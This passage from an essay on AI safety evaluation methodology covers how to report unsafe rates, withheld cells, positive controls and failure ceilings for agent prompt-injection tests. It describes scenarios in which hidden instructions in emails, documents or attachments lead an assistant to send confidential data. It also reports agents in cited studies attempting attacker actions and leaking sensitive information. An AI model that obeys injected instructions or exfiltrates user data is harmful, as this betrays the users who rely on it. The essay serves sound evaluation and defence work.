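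This approach requires real data on use, and the scenarios must resemble the situations they stand for. Li, Fung and colleagues say their benchmark can't be used to estimate how often incidents will occur in deployment. Attackers also adapt, so if attachments turn out to be the easiest route, their share will rise above 5%. Frequency doesn't measure how serious a harm is, so to estimate expected damage, a company would also have to multiply each rate by the cost of that kind of harm. Evaluators should fix whatever weights they use before they see the results, because otherwise they could choose weights that favour one model.

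### Sharing information between scenarios

A hierarchical model is a compromise between pooling all scenarios and estimating each one separately. It assumes that each scenario has its own true rate, drawn from a common distribution that is estimated from all the data. This pulls each scenario's estimate towards the overall average, most strongly for scenarios with few runs.

In a simple version, the common distribution is a beta distribution with parameters a and b, and the estimate for a scenario with U unsafe runs out of n is

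(U + a)/(n + a + b).

Suppose the data from many similar scenarios give a = 2 and b = 8. These values correspond to an average rate of 20% and influence the estimate as much as ten extra runs would. A new scenario with 3 unsafe runs out of 5 then gets an estimate of 5/15, or 33%, instead of the observed 60%. With 30 unsafe runs out of 50, the estimate is 32/60, or 53%, which is much closer to the observed rate. This guards against taking an extreme result from a few runs at face value.

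Keller and colleagues used a related method, the generalized linear mixed model, on 22 language models and three benchmarks. When its assumptions fit the data, its estimates were similar to ordinary averages but had narrower intervals. The method also separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. NIST describes two sets of reasoning problems on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On problems about tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some than on others. On problems about logical fallacies, difficulty varied less between questions, but answers to the same question were less consistent. In a safety test, the first pattern would suggest looking for the dangerous situations, while the second would suggest that any situation can occasionally go wrong.

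The narrower intervals are justified only if, before seeing the results, nobody would have a reason to expect a higher rate in one scenario than in another. They also require enough scenarios to estimate the common distribution, and three are too few. If the assumption is wrong, the estimate for the most dangerous scenario is distorted most. With a = 2 and b = 8, Scenario A's 46 out of 48 becomes 48/58, or 82.8%. The model lowers the estimate by 13 points because other scenarios were safer, which makes no sense if an instruction in an email is more persuasive than one in a shared document. Results that cluster near 0% and 100% are also a problem, because a distribution with a single peak in the middle fits them badly.

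### Why no weighting can rescue a dead scenario

Scenario B contains no information about how the model responds to an instruction in an attachment, but each of these methods needs a rate for it. Using its 0% in an equal-weight average of the three scenarios gives 36.9%. If the attachment had arrived, B's rate could have been as high as 100%, which would have made the average 70.3%. With the weights from expected use, B counts for less, and the result lies between 70.8% and 75.8%. The width of each range equals B's weight, so more runs of B without the attachment would not narrow it.

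A hierarchical model gives an estimate for B even with no delivered runs. The formula puts B's rate at 2/10, or 20%, which is just the average of the other scenarios. That may be a reasonable guess about attachments, but the evaluators could have made it without running B. If they enter the 48 completed runs as real zeros, the estimate for B drops to 3.4%. The false zeros also lower the common average when the model is fitted, which lowers the estimates for scenarios that worked.

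Evaluators can leave out B and average A and C with equal weights, which gives 55.4%. This rate covers only emails and shared documents, so evaluators have to label it as excluding attachments.

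## When to withhold a cell

Evaluators who leave Scenario B out of an average still have to decide what to print in its own row. It has 48 completed runs and no unsafe ones, so a spreadsheet will show a rate of 0%, with an interval from 0% to 7.4%. They can instead print a *withheld cell*, which gives the counts and a reason but no rate.

### Four meanings of 0%

| What happened | Example | What to print |
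|---|---|---|
| The model met a working test and behaved safely | An assistant reads the hidden instruction in 48 runs and ignores it each time | 0%, with its interval |
| The test condition never reached the model | Scenario B | No rate |
| The scenario or the grader could not register harm | The grader looks for a tool that the agent doesn't have | No rate until someone repairs it |
| Too few runs remain | 0 unsafe runs out of 4 delivered | The counts, with a very wide interval or no rate |

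Two of these zeros appear in *PACE*, which studies a defence against malicious instructions. One of its benchmarks, InjecAgent, tests data theft in two stages. The agent first fetches private data and then sends it to the attacker. The second-stage rate is calculated only over cases in which the first stage succeeded. With the defence on, that rate is 0.0% for both DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-27B.

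DeepSeek's first-stage rate was 3.12%, or 17 of the benchmark's 544 data-theft cases, so its second-stage zero is 0 out of 17. The exact 95% confidence interval for that zero extends up to 19.5%. Qwen's first-stage rate was zero, so its second-stage zero is 0 out of 0. Li and colleagues rightly say to print "N/A (0 eligible)" in such a cell, never a measured zero, but their table prints a zero for Qwen. They leave both models' cells out of their main comparison, so this error doesn't affect their headline result.

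Extra rates can separate some of the meanings. *SkillHarm* (2026) plants attacks in add-on skills for agents and reports how often the attack succeeds, how often it succeeds when the agent engages with the poisoned file, and how often the agent notices something suspicious and refuses. The refusal rate is positive evidence of safe behaviour, whereas the absence of harm is consistent with all four rows of the table. A language model judges engagement and refusal from the transcript, so searching the saved model inputs would give better evidence that the attack was delivered.

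### Assay sensitivity

Drug trials face the same ambiguity. ICH E10, a guideline the FDA published in the United States, uses the term *assay sensitivity* for a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a weaker or useless one. When a new drug does no better than a placebo, either the drug doesn't work or the trial could not have detected its effect. The second possibility is common. For depression, anxiety and several other conditions, drugs that many trials have shown to work still regularly fail to beat a placebo in well-controlled trials.

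The guideline recommends a trial in which one group receives the new drug, another a placebo and a third a drug already known to work. If the known drug beats the placebo and the new one doesn't, the trial was able to detect an effective drug, so the result counts against the new one. If neither beats the placebo, the trial provides little evidence about either drug.

It also warns that researchers who hope to find no difference have less incentive to run a careful trial than those who hope to find one, because most mistakes, such as patients skipping their tablets or doctors misclassifying outcomes, make differences harder to see. Safety evaluations often have the same problem. Developers hope to publish a low unsafe rate, and lost attachments, missing tools and graders that overlook harm all lower it.

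Researchers can rely on past trials instead of a placebo group if similar trials have regularly detected the effect and the new one is run in the same way. Evaluators similarly trust a benchmark because it has exposed failures in other models. *PACE* shows why the new test must also be run in the same way. Qwen without a defence followed between 13% and 89% of attacks, depending on their type, on the full version of a benchmark called ASB. The same undefended model followed none in the 280 ASB cases that Li and colleagues used to test the parts of their defence separately.

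It also completed none of the 280 ordinary tasks, compared with about 30% on the full benchmark, and Li and colleagues could not explain why. The selected cases had a different mix of tasks, but even if the true attack success rate were 13%, it would be almost impossible for all 280 attacks to fail by chance, so something in the setup had probably stopped working.

### Controls for a suspicious zero

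Suppose the office assistant's evaluators repair the mailbox and run Scenario B again. Two runs crash as before, the hidden instruction reaches the model in the other 48, and the assistant never sends the spreadsheet. The interval from 0% to 7.4% now has the correct denominator, but the evaluators still don't know whether the scenario could have produced an unsafe run. Four controls help to find out:

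| Control | Expected result | If the result is different |
|---|---|---|
| Run the scenario without the hidden instruction | The assistant finishes the task and sends nothing | The harm has another cause, or the grader flags ordinary work |
| Run a reference model known to obey such instructions | It sends the spreadsheet in most runs | The scenario is dead or the attack is weak |
| Give the grader a record with planted harm | The grader marks it unsafe | The grader can't recognise the harm |
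| Have the user openly ask for the spreadsheet to be emailed | The assistant sends it | The tools may make the unsafe action impossible |

The run without the instruction corresponds to the placebo. It adds little when the main result is zero, because both rates should be zero, but it is very good at catching false alarms. Shaw scored 258 attack runs in two ways. The audited benchmark's rule, which counted any use of the attacker's target tool as a success, gave a success rate of 21.7%. Scoring by what the agent had done with the tool gave 1.2%. Running the tasks without any attack would have exposed the error, because the benchmark would have reported successful attacks when nobody was attacking.

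The benchmark's original results already contained such a clue, because they showed many legitimate requests being wrongly rejected by an agent that had no defence to reject them. All the scenarios shared one small set of emails and files, so many tasks required documents that did not exist, and the software counted the resulting failures as rejections by the defence.

A reference model is the most informative control for a zero because it tests the tools, the payload and the grader together. It needs few runs if it fails reliably. A model that obeys the instruction 90% of the time would stay safe in ten straight runs about once in 10 billion tries, so ten safe runs mean that something is broken. If the model obeys only 10% of the time, it would stay safe in all ten runs in 35% of tries, and the result tells us almost nothing.

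The comparison with a known drug has limits. In a trial, similar patients receive each drug, but a reference model differs from the model being tested. It may open a document that the new model leaves closed, so its failure doesn't show that the payload reaches the new model. It may also follow a crude attack that no current model would follow. With no defence in place, the frontier model GPT-5.6 Terra followed one of the 43 attacks in Shaw's corrected benchmark. That result shows that one scenario can register harm, but it doesn't by itself provide a positive control for the other 42.

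For the third control, evaluators write a record in which the harm has definitely occurred and check the grader's verdict. The record should include less obvious forms of the harm, such as the spreadsheet's contents pasted into the body of an email, because a grader that checks only attachments would miss them. Software can catch some faults before any run. Shaw's version also won't start if an attack's success condition refers to a tool that doesn't exist or a column missing from every database table, since that condition could never be met. Shaw calls a scenario schema-valid if the software can load it, and measurement-valid only if the quantity it is meant to measure can be observed when it runs.

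Detectors need the same check. Song and colleagues compared several systems that flag attacks, and some had a false-alarm rate of 0% because they flagged nothing, including the real attacks. The table marks such results with a two-letter label for all-negative predictions, so that readers don't mistake the 0% for precision.

The last control checks the model's ability as well as the tools. It should use the same file and email function as the harmful action, because an assistant that can summarise an attachment may still be unable to send one. Shaw first gives each model ten trivial tool tasks. These tasks showed that a fault in the test environment had led to an earlier, mistaken finding that one model could not use tools.

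### The health-statistics standard

A working scenario can still leave too few runs. Statistical agencies have long had rules for this, and one of the clearest comes from the US National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS). Parker, Talih and Malec (2017), in *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions*, explain that many of the agency's publications have no room for confidence intervals, so it needs an automatic rule for deciding which percentages are reliable enough to print. Leaving aside a test that applies only to complex surveys, the rule works like this:

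1. If there are fewer than 30 people in the denominator, withhold the percentage. The effective sample size must also be at least 30.
2. Calculate the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval. If it is 30 percentage points wide or wider, withhold.
3. If it is at most 5 points wide, publish, unless the count is zero.
4. If the width is in between, divide it by the percentage itself. If the result is over 130%, withhold. Otherwise publish.
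5. If the count is zero, or includes everyone, and the percentage passes the other tests, a person reviews it before publication.

Here is the rule applied to the office assistant and to two invented cells:

| Cell | Rate | Exact interval | Width | Width ÷ rate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, delivered | 46/48 = 95.8% | 85.7% to 99.5% | 13.7 points | 14% | Publish |
| B, delivered | 0/0 | None | None | None | Withhold |
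| C, delivered | 6/30 = 20% | 7.7% to 38.6% | 30.9 points | 154% | Withhold |
| C, all runs | 6/50 = 12% | 4.5% to 24.3% | 19.8 points | 165% | Withhold |
| Invented | 9/45 = 20% | 9.6% to 34.6% | 25.0 points | 125% | Publish |
| Invented | 4/100 = 4% | 1.1% to 9.9% | 8.8 points | 221% | Withhold |

Scenario C has exactly the minimum number of delivered runs and misses the width limit by less than a point. With 15 more delivered runs and the same rate, it would pass.

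The minimum of 30 is easy to understand and stops anyone from reporting 0% from one or two runs. But it also removes some clear results. If a model is unsafe in all 12 delivered runs, the exact interval is 73.5% to 100%, which is enough to show a problem without 18 more runs. A count of runs can also overstate the evidence. The 50 runs of ten wordings discussed earlier were equivalent to about 17 independent runs at a correlation of 0.5, so that cell would fail the effective-size test.

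The relative test in step 4 is a poor fit for safety tests because it can withhold useful results. Four unsafe runs out of 100, for example, show that the model sometimes misbehaves and that its rate is probably below 10%, but the relative test withholds the figure. The limit on absolute width works better because it depends on how much the data narrow down the rate.

The relative test can also give different results for a rate and its complement. C's unsafe rate over all runs is 12%, which fails because its interval is 165% as wide as the rate itself. The complement, 88%, has an equally wide interval but passes because the relative width is only 22%. Parker and colleagues would print the 88% with a footnote that its complement may be unreliable. A developer who reported the share of runs that were not unsafe would therefore get more figures into the table than one who reported unsafe rates.

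The rule handles zeros awkwardly. A zero reaches the reviewer if its interval is at most 5 points wide, which takes 72 runs. If the interval is wider, step 4 would require dividing by zero. Parker and colleagues want a person to look at a count of zero because it can be important, for instance when a disease is rare. Safety evaluators could copy this part of the standard almost unchanged, with the reviewer asking for the delivery records and the results of the four controls.

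### PACE's ceiling on technical failures

Li and colleagues limit technical failures to 5% of each cell, a figure they fixed before the main runs. Technical failures include timeouts that persist after the permitted retries, unreadable output from the benchmark's own scorer, runs in which the defence was never called, and crashes of the simulated tools. They move any cell above this limit from the main table to an appendix, where they report the causes of its failures and its denominators with and without retries.

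This is better than deleting the cell, because readers can see that it exists and why it moved. It also stops a broken tool from counting as a success for the defence. Each rate is supposed to come with its numerator, its valid denominator, and the numbers of invalid runs and technical failures. The paper's tables print only rounded rates and leave the counts to the run records, so someone with only the paper can't tell how close a cell came to the ceiling.

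A 5% ceiling on failed runs keeps the worst-case bounds on a rate within 5 percentage points of each other. That is narrow enough for a cell where half the runs are unsafe, but too wide to support a claim that a model misbehaves less than 1% of the time. If all the failed runs would have been unsafe, they alone could bring the rate to 5%. In a cell with fewer than 20 runs, a single failure exceeds the ceiling.

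If the ceiling is the only rule applied to the office assistant, A and B pass with 2 errored runs out of 50 (4%) each, and C fails with 20%. That keeps B, which tested nothing because its mailbox was broken, and removes C, in which the model sent confidential data. Li and colleagues' definition of a technical failure might well cover B's mailbox, but only if somebody noticed the fault, and the runs looked normal.

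Evaluators also need to decide whether errors caused by the model itself count toward the ceiling. In the earlier example, six of C's ten errored runs were loops, and only the other four (8%) were technical failures. If loops counted, evaluators would withhold results for the models that looped most, even though looping is itself a finding about those models.

### Objections to withholding

The most serious objection is that withholding can hide unwelcome results. A developer who sees 20% in Scenario C could cite the wide interval as a reason to drop the row, while keeping an equally uncertain row with a flattering rate. Even honest withholding can deprive readers of useful information. A presentation by an NCHS statistician, published by the FCSM, a committee of US statistical agencies, gives arguments for and against withholding. The arguments against it are that imprecise estimates can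 be informative, and that some small groups may never reach the usual standard although decisions about them still need data. The argument for it is that infographics and social media posts omit the caveats, and readers then misinterpret the number.

Evaluators can answer most of this objection by fixing the rules before the first run, applying them to every model, and publishing the counts behind each withheld rate with the reason for withholding it. Withholding the counts as well would be concealment. With the counts published, anyone can divide 6 by 30 and will see the denominator in doing so. The presentation makes a similar point about the agency's own data, nearly all of which is public, and suggests that people who calculate an estimate themselves may interpret it better.

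Stating the reason for withholding a cell matters most when the problem is bias rather than sample size, as in Scenario B. The *Small Numbers Reporting Guidelines* from Oregon's Office of Health Analytics offer a precedent. They allow analysts to suppress a biased survey result and suggest printing "not available due to selection bias" in its place.

Thresholds are also arbitrary, as critics say, since a cell with 30 runs is barely more reliable than one with 29. The outcome can depend on how the interval is calculated. C's Wilson interval is 27.8 points wide and would meet the 30-point limit, but its exact interval does not. Health statisticians don't all use the same thresholds. The CDC judged survey estimates from earlier years by their relative standard error, and the DRC, a US centre for data on children's health, uses a modified version of the NCHS standard.

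A threshold fixed in advance is still arbitrary, but nobody can choose it to suit a particular result. The threshold also matters much less when a table includes intervals. The NCHS rule exists mainly because many NCHS publications omit intervals, but an AI safety paper nearly always has room for them. Imprecision alone is therefore a weak reason to withhold a cell from a full table, though a good reason to keep it out of a headline. An undelivered condition or a dead scenario is a stronger reason to withhold a cell, because an interval doesn't reveal either problem.

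The third objection is that a zero over all runs may correctly describe a whole system. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (2026) points out that an attack success rate doesn't show whether the model recognised the malicious content or the software around it stopped the action. A company that buys the complete system may not care which of the two prevented the attack.

In *PACE*, for example, Li and colleagues chose 30 combinations of user task and attack goal, then had a copy of the model under attack rewrite each attack for up to 50 attempts. Without a defence, 21 of the 30 attacks eventually succeeded, but none did with the defence. The Wilson upper limit for that 0% is 11.4%, and the 21 successes show that the test could register harm. But in 14 of the 30 combinations, the defended agent did try to carry out the attacker's action, and the guard blocked all 157 attempts. The 0% is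 correct for the agent with its guard but would be badly wrong as a description of the model itself.

So evaluators should publish such a zero, labeled as an all-run rate for a named system, alongside the system's success rate on ordinary tasks. In the same paper, CaMeL scores 0% on both measures on the AgentDyn benchmark with two of the three models. These grounds don't justify publishing B's all-run zero, because it came from a fault in the test software.

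### The finished table

For the original 150 runs, the evaluators could publish this:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled runs | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Errored | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Completed, delivery not confirmed | 0 | 48 | 10 |
| Delivered | 48 | 0 | 30 |
| Unsafe | 46 | 0 | 6 |
| Delivered-only rate, Wilson interval | 95.8% (86.0% to 98.8%) | Withheld | 20.0% (9.5% to 37.3%) |
| All-run rate, bounds for errored runs | 92% (92% to 96%) | Withheld | 12% (12% to 32%) |
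| Note | None | A software fault kept the attachment out of the mailbox | 20% of runs errored |

Scenarios A and C do not need a reference model, because their unsafe runs already show that they can register harm, provided someone has checked that the verdicts are correct. Scenario B needs to be repaired and rerun. If the result is still zero, it also needs the four controls.

Whether to withhold C is a matter of judgement. Applying the NCHS width limit or PACE's ceiling would remove both of its rates from the main table, and the note would read "withheld: exact interval 31 points wide, 20% of runs errored". Reporting C with its bounds seems better here, because the six unsafe runs are real and the table shows how uncertain the rates are. The errored runs also affect the delivered-only rate, since some may have received the instruction before they failed. If all ten did, that rate could be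 anywhere from 15% (6/40) to 40% (16/40).

More runs would make the confidence interval narrow enough. If 60% of runs still deliver the test condition, about 75 scheduled runs would give 45 delivered runs, enough to pass the NCHS rule at a measured rate of 20%. The evaluators should fix the new total in advance and not stop as soon as the measured rate looks better. They should also find out why a fifth of the runs fail, because extra runs would not bring that share under 5%.

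### Terminated runs and criteria that don't apply

*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026), a joint test by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea, already includes several of these columns. It gave three unnamed models 12 office, customer-service and personal tasks that involved sensitive data but no attacker. Each institute built its own test software and ran every task ten times per model. A language model then checked each run against yes-or-no criteria, such as whether an email to a customer contained internal notes.

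Some safety criteria make sense only if the agent has done something first. If it never sent the email, nobody can judge what the email leaked, so the judge marks the criterion "not applicable" and it drops out of the safety rate. Baek and colleagues realised that this creates a new problem, because an agent that often fails early could score well on the few criteria that remain. They therefore print the share of criteria that did not apply. These are the counts for Korea's six tasks in Korea's software:

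| Model | Safety criteria | Not applicable | Met | Broken | Met, of those that applied | Broken, of all criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 350 | 16 (4.6%) | 280 | 54 | 83.8% | 15.4% |
| B | 350 | 30 (8.6%) | 292 | 28 | 91.2% | 8.0% |
| C | 350 | 67 (19.1%) | 227 | 56 | 80.2% | 16.0% |

Model C broke slightly more criteria than Model A, even though it had fewer opportunities to do so. The last two columns correspond to a delivered-only rate and an all-run rate. A reader needs both to see that the gap would probably grow if C finished more of its tasks.

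The share of safety criteria that don't apply depends on the test software as well as the model. On Singapore's six tasks, 2.1% of the criteria for model A did not apply in Singapore's software, compared with 12.8% in Korea's.

In one evaluation, a judge marked a run as safe even though the test condition was never delivered. The agent had to summarise a list of software issues without repeating the sensitive data in them, but it read only the titles. The judge called the failure to open the issues an "effective protective measure". A human reviewer marked the criterion as not applicable because the agent had never seen the data it was supposed to protect. The human verdict is better because the task required reading the issues. If the titles had been enough, leaving the issues unopened would have been good practice, and the judge's view would have had some merit.

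The table also has a column for terminated runs, which Baek and colleagues leave out of their rates. On Korea's tasks in Singapore's software, 4 of model A's 60 runs were terminated, 5 of model B's and 8 of model C's. These runs did not finish within the set limit, so most of them are probably outcomes that belong in the denominator. Counting all 60 runs lowers the share of model C's runs that were both fully correct and fully safe from 19.2% (10/52) to 16.7% (10/60).

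Readers can make this correction, and also catch a misprint, because the table prints counts beside the percentages. Singapore's results give model A a safety rate of 80.0% on Singapore's tasks, with 242 of 284 criteria met. That is 85.2%, and the 80.0% matches the model's correctness rate in the next column.

The table has no intervals and doesn't give the cause of each termination. Each single-task result rests on ten runs, so the NCHS minimum would withhold them all. In one task, a pushy customer asks about a delayed laptop and wants to know the supplier's prices. In Singapore's software, models A and C met all the correctness criteria in this task, but neither was fully safe in any of its ten runs. The exact upper limit on each model's rate of fully safe runs is 30.8%, so this result would fail the width test too. It is still one of the most useful findings in the study, and "0/10, interval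 0% to 30.8%" would be better than a blank cell.
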